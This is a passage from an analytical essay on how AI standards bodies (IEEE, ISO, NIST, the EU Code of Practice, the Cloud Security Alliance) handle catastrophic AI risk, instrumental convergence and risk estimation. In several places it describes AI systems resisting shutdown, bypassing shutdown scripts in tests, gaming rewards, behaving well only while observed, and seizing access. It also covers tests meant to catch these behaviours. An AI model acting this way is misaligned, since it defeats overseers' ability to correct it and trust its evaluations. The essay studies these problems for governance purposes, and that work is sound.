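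Some related ideas remain in the executive summary of the First Edition. The initiative mentioned warnings about "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", and wanted governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines and to keep effective human control over them. This recommendation is the closest the summary comes to corrigibility, but it doesn't address what happens if people want to take back a decision they have delegated and the machine has reason to keep it.

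The aim of making systems understandable fared better. In version 1, the AGI committee wanted teams to "work to" make systems transparent, partly so the teams could be sure of avoiding dangerous behaviour. One of the eight general principles in the First Edition is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". This demand is stronger and could help an engineer catch an unwanted sub-goal, but the principle is not tied to that purpose.

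The other seven principles are worded like requirements. Under one of them, creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of their systems in operation. Read literally, this includes everything Omohundro and Bostrom feared, along with every other risk, but it gives an engineer no reason to look for resource acquisition or resistance to shutdown in particular.

Readers can see this omission only because IEEE kept the earlier versions and acknowledged the gap. The First Edition names the AGI committee but does not describe what it had argued. The thesis had not entered a standard by another route either. By the time of version 2, the initiative had inspired eleven IEEE standards projects, on subjects such as transparency, algorithmic bias and children's data. The project closest to the AGI chapter became IEEE 7009.

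### P3395 and "rogue AI's"

In September 2023 IEEE authorised a later project, P3395, the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, under the astrophysicist Marina Cortês. Its scope covers AI risks "such as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had published the same four categories, in the same order, a few months earlier. Instrumental convergence belongs under rogue AI, so it could return to an IEEE document through this standard.

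P3395, unlike *Ethically Aligned Design*, is meant to become a standard. In April 2026 IEEE still listed it as an active project, meaning the group had permission to write a standard but had not yet published one. The group is supposed to define terms and set out a "risk abatement strategy for the behavior of AI models". Until it publishes a text, its white papers are the best guide to its members' thinking, though neither the members nor IEEE treat the papers as consensus documents.

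The first white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), is mostly about misinformation, accountability, privacy and the stability of infrastructure. Its central concern is cascade failure, in which one fault spreads through connected systems until supply chains or banks stop working. Its example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled some 8.5 million computers in July 2024. Cortês and colleagues concede that AI did not cause the failure, but think dependence on AI could make similar ones more common. They recommend forbidding single points of failure in critical infrastructure and testing software properly before release, with the closest scrutiny for automatic updates.

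The white paper aims to reduce failures caused by what it calls "algorithmic incompetence". Omohundro's argument was about competent systems. His chess robot has a reason to resist shutdown even when it works correctly, and better testing for faults would not remove that reason. Some of the same precautions might still help, since a power grid without a single point of failure is harder for either a bad update or an agent with a bad goal to bring down. But an engineer who learned about AI risk from this white paper would look for broken components and might not think to check whether a working one had the wrong incentives.

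The paper's section on AGI, headed "The apocalypse" in quotation marks, and the next section, "Doom thinking", together take up about a page. In the introduction, Cortês and colleagues describe "doomerism" and hype as opposite obstacles to judging what current models can do. They also cite Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who thinks regulators should focus on how people use a technology because nobody may fully understand the technology itself. A standard that followed this advice would require little about a model's incentives.

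OpenAI reported in January 2024 that its models were at most mildly useful to someone trying to create a biological threat. Cortês and colleagues object that the study's sample was too small to support a strong claim of no effect, and that a company afraid of finding a danger may design a study that is unlikely to find one. Both objections would apply equally to a test of whether an agent resists shutdown.

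They also argue that a group writing a global standard should publish its assumptions before its results, so that readers can interpret the results with those assumptions in mind. If the P3395 group does this, it could state whether it accepts the instrumental convergence thesis, rejects it or has no position. TS 8200 does not state its position on the thesis.

In the third white paper, Tambouratzis and colleagues summarise eight problems that another IEEE publication, a 2024 report on technology "megatrends", associates with AGI. They include explainability, privacy, biased data, energy use, reliability and the concentration of the technology in a few rich companies. None concerns a system's goals. In 2016 IEEE's volunteers had used "AGI" for systems that might resist correction, whereas the 2024 report linked the term to problems that ordinary AI already has. This looks like substitution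 of familiar problems for the earlier concern, although the report's writers may never have seen the 2016 chapter.

Another passage in the same white paper is much closer to the older concerns. In it, Tambouratzis and colleagues discuss models that reason step by step before they answer, which were new in 2024. They warn that the reasoning such a model presents may differ from the reasoning it used, and that people may trust the explanation without checking it. An auditor who reads an agent's log to find its instrumental goals faces the same problem. They don't explain why a model might have an incentive to present false reasoning, but a requirement to check for the discrepancy would be useful whatever its cause.

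IEEE also has a related project, P3396, on assessing AI risk. In *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, Tong, Cortês and colleagues divide risks into process risks, which come from how people build or operate a system, and outcome risks, which appear in its outputs and their effects on the world. They argue that rules for generative AI should prioritize outcomes. An agent that has reason to avoid shutdown but has not yet had the chance creates no bad outcome, so an assessor with that priority might not consider it until late. The assessor could still record the agent's incentive as a process risk.

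In February 2026 IEEE authorised another project, on the safety and reliability of large language models. Its scope excludes crimes that users deliberately commit with a model, which would fall under the first of P3395's four categories. The drafters are to specify "architectural layers for targeted intervention and control" and techniques that keep a model within bounds. The AGI committee of 2016 would have counted such bounds as fail-safes, unless they also removed the model's reasons to get around them.

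## How lists of catastrophic risks change in ISO, NIST and industry documents

Most committees, unlike IEEE's P3395 group, build their own lists of AI risks, where a term from AI risk research may appear next to copyright or hate speech. Readers interpret the term partly from its heading and the items around it, so its meaning can change even when the drafters copy the wording exactly.

An early outline of ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, dated 26 June 2024, has several examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body, circulated it with a proposal for new work in SC 42. Whole clauses are blank, so it records only how some engineers first sorted these ideas. ISO has never recommended that anyone follow it.

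China's national standards body made the proposal. ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) names Qing An of Alibaba, which develops AI models, as project leader. The proposers argued that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and that no ISO standard identifies who should deal with such risks. Ziosi and colleagues later made a similar complaint about risk management standards in general.

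The drafters took ISO 31000's link between risk and objectives literally. They listed eight objectives for a generative AI system, such as fairness and privacy, and treated anything that could hinder one of them as a risk. In the introduction they paired five of their nine dangers with a benefit, which also fits ISO 31000, where an effect can be good or bad. For example, easier access to knowledge might help somebody make a weapon, but it also makes researchers more productive.

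### What counts as catastrophic

AI risk researchers call the worst catastrophes "existential". Bales (2025) cites two examples from the philosopher Toby Ord: a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

Clause 5.3 of the outline is headed "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". It covers easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and help with hacking and phishing, both of which could lead to a catastrophe in the older sense. The drafters also include obscene, degrading or abusive content, false information, and "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems. Such content can ruin lives, especially when it includes sexual images of children, but it doesn't threaten civilisation. Calling all of these risks catastrophic can't help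 a company decide which to deal with first.

None of the four kinds of change describes a term whose meaning broadens. Substitution is the nearest, since "catastrophic" in this clause seems to mean little more than "seriously harmful". The words "by generated knowledge" also narrow the term. The heading would cover a chatbot that explained how to shut down a power grid, but not an agent that shut one down by itself. The heading also mentions the environment, but none of the entries do.

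A hypothetical company that makes a portrait app could add a filter for nude images and report progress on "no catastrophic threat". The report would be accurate under Clause 5.3, but it would probably mislead an investor.

"Value lock-in", another entry in the clause, is harder to classify. The philosopher William MacAskill used it in 2022 for an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time, perhaps because a government with very capable AI can suppress every challenge. This is close to Ord's permanent dictatorship and clearly belongs under "catastrophic". But in 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock", a milder problem in which language models learn from old text and keep repeating its outlook after society's views have changed.

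The drafters put the phrase in quotation marks, between "homogenizing consequences" and obscene content, and didn't explain it. The heading suggests MacAskill's meaning, but the items on either side suggest the milder one, which would mean the milder meaning has replaced his. A company could reduce the milder problem by training its model on newer text, whereas MacAskill's problem calls for limits on who controls the most capable systems.

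The clause would also be hard to apply as written, because each entry begins "Generated knowledge shall fully consider". Generated text can't consider anything, so the requirement falls on nobody. To finish turning the list into requirements, the drafters would have to write something like "the provider shall test whether the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent".

### Specification gaming and human autonomy

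Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind helped to establish "specification gaming" as the name for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designers intended. In a well-known example, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

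If R is the score the designers wrote down and U is how much they would value the result, gaming is possible whenever there are two behaviours, a and b, with

R(a) > R(b) and U(a) < U(b).

A system that chooses by R alone will prefer a, though its designers would prefer b.

Clause 5.4 is headed "Avoid societal-scale specification gaming like incitement, deception and instigation". Its entries cover "social hacking" (exploiting people's weaknesses to win their trust), addiction, encouragement of self-harm, and dangerous or violent recommendations.

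Some of this could be specification gaming. A company might train a companion chatbot to maximise the minutes people spend with it, assuming that people stay when they are enjoying themselves. If the chatbot learns to make lonely users dependent on it, R goes up and U goes down. A propagandist who asks a model for inflammatory posts and gets them is a different case, because the model does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's aims.

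The drafters seem to have been thinking of propagandists at least some of the time. Their table of risk sources lists the same three words, incitement, deception and instigation, under "malicious use", as things people might do with a system. The change is therefore mostly a substitution. In terms of the Hendrycks typology, it moves specification gaming from rogue AIs to malicious use.

The outline also includes the original idea, but under "human autonomy" in Clause 5.2. The drafters warned there that "mis-specification of system goals" can keep a model from operating as intended. They also wanted to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy".

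One example is deceptive reward hacking. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed ordinary reward hacking in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might disable its own vision instead of cleaning. A deceptive robot would clean properly while somebody watched and push the dirt under the carpet when nobody did. The drafters described models that learn to "act differently under human supervision and in unsupervised setups to get higher rewards". That is close to what researchers mean, and it includes what matters most to an inspector, that good behaviour under observation may not continue.

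Their other example, auto-induced distributional shift, is David Krueger and colleagues' term for a model changing the data it will later receive. For instance, a news recommender might gradually make its readers' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned that a training method can give a model an incentive to do this without the developers noticing. The drafters kept the effect but left out the hidden incentive, a small omission.

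Human autonomy usually means people's freedom to make up their own minds. Clause 5.4, on manipulation, covers threats to that freedom, while Clause 5.2 covers misspecified goals and reward hacking. Each clause's heading roughly describes the other clause's content rather than its own.

The headings matter because the drafters repeated them in Clause 7, where a company is supposed to assess the consequences and likelihood of each risk. A company that looked up "specification gaming" there would assess propaganda and addiction instead. Clause 7 and the clauses on treatment and controls have no text yet, so this would be easy to correct.

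Clause 5.2 does not mention acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, so it leaves out most of the instrumental convergence thesis. The drafters worried about "uncontrollable" autonomy, but the 16 standards they compared with their project did not include TS 8200, SC 42's own document on controllability.

### Who would have to act

The drafters assigned each source of risk to a stage in a system's life and to the organisations responsible at that stage. They put reward hacking under design and development, as a risk of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and held the data provider and the developers of the original and fine-tuned models responsible for it. These assignments are more useful than those in the *Safer Agentic AI* draft, which gave every requirement on instrumental goals to all five duty-holders.

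But the drafters described testing as "the same risk source as in conventional AI". A test could miss a model that acts differently under supervision, so evaluators and auditors need the warning most, but their row of the table omits it. Reward hacking is also absent from the rows on operation and monitoring, when people would be most likely to see what the model does when it detects no supervision.

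For malicious use, the drafters made the AI provider and regulators responsible, because they thought malicious users were hard to manage "on the generative model layer". A provider can ban a user or notice a suspicious series of requests, but a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data. Once the developer has published a model for anyone to download, there may also be no provider to ban anyone. This division of responsibility suits Alibaba, which publishes models this way, but that alone doesn't make it wrong.

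### Phrases from NIST

Some of the outline's wording almost certainly came from a draft of NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. NIST published the draft in late April 2024, two months before the date on the outline, and the final version a month after that date. According to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the draft identified 12 risks and more than 400 actions that developers could take.

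Lawyers who summarised the draft repeated many of its phrases. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) lists "dangerous or violent recommendations" among the risks, and the National Law Review lists "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", both phrases that the ISO drafters used.

| ISO outline, June 2024 | NIST draft, April 2024 | NIST final version, July 2024 |
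|---|---|---|
| "dangerous or violent recommendations" | The same | "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" |
| "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" | The same | The same |
| "emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems" | The same | Emotional entanglement "with GAI systems" |
| Misspecified goals can cause a model not to operate as intended | Misspecified goals, under "human-AI configuration" | Not in the definitions of the risks |
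| "hallucination" | "confabulation" | "confabulation" |

An abbreviation shows that the ISO drafters borrowed from NIST. They wrote "generative AI" everywhere except in the entry on emotional entanglement, where they used NIST's abbreviation, "GAI", which is missing from the outline's own list.

The drafters didn't copy everything, as the last row of the table shows. Value lock-in, specification gaming and reward hacking are not among NIST's 12 risks either, so those terms probably came from another source. The drafters didn't cite one, and all ten items in their bibliography are ISO/IEC documents, so a later drafter would have to look elsewhere to check what "specification gaming" means.

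The meaning of "catastrophic" broadened when the ISO drafters moved several of NIST's 12 risks under a single heading about catastrophe. NIST had listed the risks alphabetically, so their order implied nothing about which was worst.

NIST also narrowed a risk on its own list. In the draft, "human-AI configuration" covered people's over-reliance on AI systems, as well as misspecified goals and deceptive behaviour by those systems. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, summarised this risk as a misconfigured system "not working as intended", which is nearly the wording of Clause 5.2. In the final definition, NIST kept human reactions, such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement, but removed misspecified goals and deception.

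This is an omission, but NIST gave a reason that accounts for much of it. It limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence, and did not consider speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That reason was stronger in July 2024 than it is now, because researchers have since seen models bypass a shutdown script in tests. NIST left open the option of adding risks in later updates.

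### The current ISO draft

National bodies voted on the proposal between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025. ISO's ballot form does not contain the terms "catastrophic", "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", so the drafters could drop or correct all three without going beyond the scope that members saw.

The project is now called ISO/IEC TS 25568 and, like TS 8200, is due to become a technical specification. ISO opened the ballot on a committee draft on 8 May 2026, more than eight months later than the proposers had planned. They had hoped for publication in January 2027. Committee drafts go to national bodies and not to the public, and the scope on ISO's website is the same as in 2024, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the draft still uses "specification gaming" to mean incitement. The experts have had two years to notice the problem and can correct it through SC 42's comment forms,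 so anyone who cites the outline as "the ISO standard" may be criticising wording that the drafters have already abandoned.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's annex

A more recent industry project uses "catastrophic" in a sense much closer to the original. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) announced controls against "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide consequences". Its main scenarios are loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. The project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, even includes "existential harm". The new controls will extend the organisation's AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls that companies can use to secure AI systems.

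The meaning has survived, perhaps because the experts writing the annex come from AI safety as well as cybersecurity and national security, and the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety research. The same explanation fits the first chapter by IEEE's committee on artificial general intelligence.

The April 2026 plan was to write the controls by September, work out how to test them by December, run pilot audits in the first half of 2027 and publish companies' results in a registry by the end of that year. On the project page, the writing of controls continues into 2027, with the same completion date. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) was still describing controls that its experts had yet to develop, so there is no list of requirements to judge.

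The announced families of controls are autonomy limits, containment and governance of the software tools an agent may operate. Companies would supply logs, results of simulated attacks and records of incident drills as evidence. Auditors would check whether an agent can get round human approval, whether limits on its actions prevent it from escalating, and whether monitoring detects emergent behaviour. They would also check that kill switches and rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, work "under pressure".

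This is a fairly thorough conversion, but the families named so far all restrain a system, and none deals with its goals or incentives. How auditors test the kill switch will depend on what the experts decide "under pressure" means. If it means heavy traffic, auditors will test the kill switch like any other switch. If it means that an agent can finish its task only by staying on, the test would be much closer to the case of Omohundro's chess robot. The ISO drafters, by contrast, described a deceptive system quite well but put the description where few people would look for a catastrophic risk.

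The Cloud Security Alliance also promised to make the hardest AI risks something that professionals can "measure, test, and trust". Pilot audits could show that a control works on the systems in the pilot. But they can't reproduce an irreversible event, so trusting the control in a real catastrophe would still depend on judging how closely the pilot resembles it.

### The EU's systemic risks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) avoids the argument over "catastrophic" by using "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. A systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a risk can be systemic without threatening civilisation.

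Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree always to assess four systemic risks:

- help with CBRN weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Three of the four risks in the Code overlap with Clauses 5.3 and 5.4 of the ISO outline. However, the Code lists manipulation by name, so it doesn't need to use the term "specification gaming" for it. It mentions sexual abuse material among further examples that companies should consider when looking for other systemic risks. A document can therefore treat abusive images as serious without listing them on the same line as nerve agents.

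The entry on loss of control covers the older ideas more fully than any other entry in these lists. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-improvement, resistance to goal changes, and power-seeking. At least three of Bostrom's five convergent goals are recognisable among them, although the drafters did not explain why very different systems might share those goals.

METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written an example safety framework that draws mainly on this chapter. METR says the framework is meant to address "potential catastrophic risks", so at least some specialists treat the Code's systemic risks as catastrophic in practice, even though the legal term is broader.

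### Comparison with the Hendrycks typology

All four documents compared here cover malicious use at least in part, but none lists the AI race, which P3395's scope does list. This is probably because they are written to guide individual organisations, and no company can end a race alone. The drafters could still have covered how a race affects decisions inside a company, for example by forbidding managers to shorten a safety test because a rival is about to release a model.

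Organisational risks mostly remain as duties or gaps in a procedure, with little explanation of how complex systems and human error combine to cause accidents. The entries for the annex are provisional because they are based on its announced scenarios and tests.

| Document | Malicious use | AI race | Organisational risks | Rogue AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC outline (2024) | Keeps: weapons, malware, deception | Omits | Narrows to unclear accountability and poor risk evaluation | Narrows to misspecified goals, reward hacking and uncontrollable autonomy |
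| NIST AI 600-1, final (2024) | Keeps: weapons, cyberattacks, false information | Omits | Narrows mainly to third-party components and data | Omits from its 12 risks |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Keeps: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Omits | Narrows to duties, such as assigning responsibility and promoting a healthy risk culture | Keeps: loss of control, including power-seeking |
| Cloud Security Alliance annex (planned for 2027) | Narrows to resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards | Omits | Narrows to incident drills and audit evidence | Keeps the outcome, but narrows the remedy to restraints |

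## Whether likelihood and severity can express these risks

Engineers usually decide which risks to deal with first by asking how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, the two quantities that ISO/IEC Guide 51 combines in its definition of risk. Both are hard to rate for AI catastrophes, because the harm would exceed the top of most severity scales and none has happened yet, so there is no record of how often they occur.

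### Risk matrices

The *Risk Assessment Matrix* of the National Interagency Fire Center, which coordinates wildfire fighting in the United States, has five classes of likelihood and four of severity. The worst severity class, "catastrophic", covers anything that causes deaths or the loss of the system. It would include both a helicopter crash that killed one firefighter and human extinction.

Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, ranks each cell of its matrix from I, the most serious, down to IV, which means minimal concern. An accident with high consequences in the rarest column gets a III, while one with medium consequences in the likeliest column gets a II. That order makes sense for a laboratory, where a leak of toxic gas can hurt only so many people. It makes less sense when the worst event has no such limit, as two invented hazards illustrate:

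| Illustrative hazard | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Extinction | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |

Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by the toll, so by this measure the second hazard, extinction, is 800 times worse. A matrix could easily rank it lower. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, describes the scales that the IEC uses for electronic safety systems. Both hazards fall in the top severity class, "catastrophic", which covers any event that kills several people. The industrial accident is also in the top likelihood class, "frequent", for failures with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000. Extinction is on the edge of the lowest, "incredible", for those below 1 in 10 million. SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, left anything less likely than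 1 in a million a year out of its accident analysis, which would have excluded extinction.

The severity scale is easy to repair. If each row stood for ten times as many deaths as the row below, extinction would be about eight rows above the industrial accident and five columns toward the less likely side. It would then rank roughly three steps higher overall, which is consistent with a factor of 800. Some outcomes, such as permanent human disempowerment, have no death toll, but a committee could still place them on the scale by judgement.

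The likelihood cut-off is harder to give up because it screens out invented scenarios. Anyone can make up an extinction scenario and give it a 1 in 10 million chance. If a safety team ranked risks by expected deaths without testing their plausibility, each such scenario would outrank a real machine that kills someone every year, and invented scenarios could quickly fill the team's risk register.

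No one knows the chance that precisely either. Suppose the evidence shows only that the yearly chance of extinction is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is then between 8 and 8 million deaths a year. The midpoint, counting in tenfold steps, is 1 in a million, or 8,000 deaths a year. But an analyst who thinks each tenfold step is equally plausible gets an average of about 580,000, and nine tenths of that comes from the top step, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The average depends little on the best guess and mostly on whether anyone can rule out the top of the range, which a single cell in a matrix cannot show.

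### Integrity levels in IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012 uses likelihood and severity for a more modest purpose, to give a system an integrity level. This is the first step in applying the standard, which covers verification (checking that developers built what the specification required) and validation (checking that the result does what its users need). *Understanding Integrity Level Concepts* (Joannou and Wassyng, 2014) defines an integrity level as the confidence one needs that a system has certain critical properties, and warns that industries use the term differently.

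The standard's example scheme has four levels, with more checking at higher levels. An error with catastrophic consequences gets level 4 if the conditions that lead to it are reasonably likely, and level 3 if they are infrequent. An infrequent error with negligible consequences gets level 1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety* endorses the 2004 edition of the standard, with some exceptions, for software in reactor safety systems.

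IEEE-USA, the society's American policy arm, has promoted using the standard for AI since at least April 2022. Its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) suggested that NIST use integrity levels to decide which systems need the most intensive and independent checks. Its *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023), by Jeanna Matthews, argued for the standard over 22 pages. The abstract mentions worries about "even existential risks to humanity" and offers "practical and time-tested strategies" in response. IEEE Spectrum, the society's magazine, published the proposal in October 2023 as *A Roadmap for Regulating AI Programs*. According to Sumability's short summary, *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, lawmakers could adapt the standard's matrix and attach legal requirements to each tier, which would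 leave low-risk products alone.

The main advantage of an integrity level is that people can assign one without settling the probability. People who can't say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion or 1 in 1,000 can still agree that the system needs level 3 or 4. An unlikely disaster therefore still ranks near the top, whereas the matrices above would have ranked it lower or excluded it.

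Level 4 is the highest level, however, so an insulin pump that could kill one patient and an AI system that could kill everybody might get the same level and the same checks. The level also depends on what an error could do in a particular use, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. IEEE-USA recognised this in 2022 and asked NIST for separate guidance on such systems. It also warned that users might rely on a system that was following objectives contrary to their own, a milder version of Omohundro's concern. But it treated this as a transparency issue to disclose to users and did not connect it to the integrity levels.

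More checking reduces the risk from an agent's goals only if the checks can assess those goals. In *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), IEEE-USA's board asked the government to develop ways of identifying features of AI systems that could cause tests to "misinform decision makers". One such feature is a model's tendency to behave better when it recognises a test. If nobody detects this tendency, a level 4 review could produce a larger number of misleading results than a level 1 review.

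### Estimates from experts and models

People who want AI developers to estimate catastrophic risks have proposed several ways to do so without failure statistics. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) covers how to include societal-scale catastrophes in NIST's framework and later standards. Hendrycks later co-wrote the four-part typology of catastrophic risks.

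In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked at how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories assess risk. They started from an IEC standard on risk assessment, kept ten techniques, including STPA, and dropped techniques for estimating hardware reliability. They also doubted that fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine and what follows from them, would be very informative on their own about AI catastrophes, which involve politics and economics as well as components.

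They strongly recommended only three of the ten: risk typologies, the Delphi technique and the risk matrix. Risk typologies help people think of dangers they would otherwise miss. The Delphi technique collects and combines forecasts from experts, who can take part anonymously. The risk matrix, despite its faults, lets a company compare risks and set priorities. The likelihoods entered in the matrix are then mostly expert opinion, and experts can disagree widely. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent. The signatories of the BCS letter denied that AI was an existential threat. A Delphi panel could find a number between these positions, but it would reflect who was on the panel more than the actual risk.

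Koessler and Schuett also mention a matrix that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake. For engineered pandemics, a company would ask how well vaccines, hospitals and border controls could cope, instead of guessing how often somebody will try to start one. It is much easier to collect facts about defences than to estimate the frequency of an unprecedented event. This matrix seems to suit the original ideas better than the ordinary version, though it gives a company little help in choosing between two threats to the same weak point. Koessler and Schuett warn that borrowed techniques will not be enough and that companies also need to test what their models can do and tend to do.

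Regulators have found it easier to borrow rules about who manages a risk than methods for estimating it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's four duties of risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and relates them to good practice in other safety-critical industries. A company that follows it will know who has to approve an estimate but will still need a method for producing one.

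*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a sequence of events, estimates the chance of each and combines those probabilities. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. Richard Mallah, one of the paper's authors, co-chaired the IEEE committee that wrote about instrumental convergence in 2016.

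In a power grid, an assessor can draw the generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole grid. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this method doesn't carry over to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may develop a way to fail that no diagram shows. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

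Assessors start with features of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from the harms. For each path, they choose a band of likelihood and a band of severity, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. To assess whether a system might get into confidential files, for example, they use a theoretical model to identify possible routes and security tests to find out which ones work. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

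The bands can't narrow the range in the extinction example, but they do require an assessor to write down why the top of the range is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100, and another assessor can then challenge that reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance -01, Ver. 02* (2005) accepts verbal definitions of likelihood if they have objective criteria and different reviewers would reach the same result with them. To judge the bands' usefulness by this standard, two teams could assess the same model separately and compare their report cards. It isn't clear whether anybody has done this, or whether any AI developer has published a completed card for a model it released.

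### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Wasil and colleagues would leave the estimate uncertain but make the developer deal with the uncertainty. Under "affirmative safety", a regulator sets the highest acceptable chance for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer may go ahead only after showing that its activities stay below that limit. Nuclear regulators already work this way, requiring a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

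Who has the burden of proof makes a large difference to the illustrative hazard. A range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 won't stop a system if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, because the low end looks harmless, but the same range is a reason to refuse it if the developer has to prove that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. An economic argument supports putting the burden on the developer. Most of the 800 expected deaths would be among people outside the developer's organisation, and Kolt (2024) points out that organisations building AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harm spread across society.

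The paper's sample limits are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Wasil and colleagues stress that these figures are only illustrations, and the figures need more work before a regulator could use them. The limits don't specify a period, so they could apply to a year, a model or a company's existence. If every loss of control killed everybody, a 1 in 100,000 chance would still mean 80,000 expected deaths.

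The main difficulty is proving that the chance is so small. By the rule applied earlier to the office tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to support a claim that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000 per trial, and no one can run a trial of losing control of the world. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about a model's internals and training as well as its behaviour. In one proposed exam, testers would give a developer perhaps 100 models, including some trained to ignore instructions when the models inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer would have to identify these deceptive models using only cases in which all the models behaved identically.

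That exam is one of the few proposals from risk management that directly addresses the original worry, because it gives no credit for good behaviour. But it doesn't produce a probability. A developer that identified 19 of 20 deceptive models would have shown that its tools work on the kind of deception the testers planted. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability result that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

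### Outcome risks in IEEE P3396

In September 2023, IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, approved P3396, a project on evaluating AI risk. The resulting document will be a recommended practice covering risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility, so it will advise companies without binding them. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, still listed it at the pre-draft stage in June 2025.

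In their paper, Tong and colleagues argue for putting outcome risks ahead of process risks. They also sort an AI system's outputs into four types: information that people perceive, information they treat as knowledge, plans for a decision or action, and "control tokens", which grant access or direct resources. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Artificial Intelligence Automates Content Creation and Decision Support, But Risks Loom Large* reports that the types are meant to help assessors identify harms and decide who is responsible for them.

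The last type could be useful for assessing instrumental convergence. An agent that gives itself administrator rights or moves another team's credits produces a control token, which an assessor can count. Small incidents of this kind happen often enough that an assessor can measure their frequency, which is impossible for extinction. But the method relies on outputs that somebody has observed, so it works best for harms that have already begun to appear.

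In its part of the 2022 letter to NIST, IEEE's standards arm called NIST's draft definition of risk too narrow. It wanted organisations to ask, before they design anything, whether developing or deploying the system is itself a risk. It also acknowledged that a lack of suitable measures could be an obstacle.

### What nuclear and aviation engineers do about rare events

Two objections apply to all these estimates. Nobody has failure data for an event that has never happened, and a capable agent does not fail at random. Unlike a worn valve, which sticks just as often whether or not an inspector is watching, an agent with a reason to avoid correction may behave well until it has a good chance of success.

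Engineers in older industries can fairly answer the first objection by pointing out that they seldom have data on their worst accidents either. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. Manufacturers calculate that chance from the reliability of the parts and a model of how the parts work together. They can't check it by waiting for crashes, because a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to log a billion hours.

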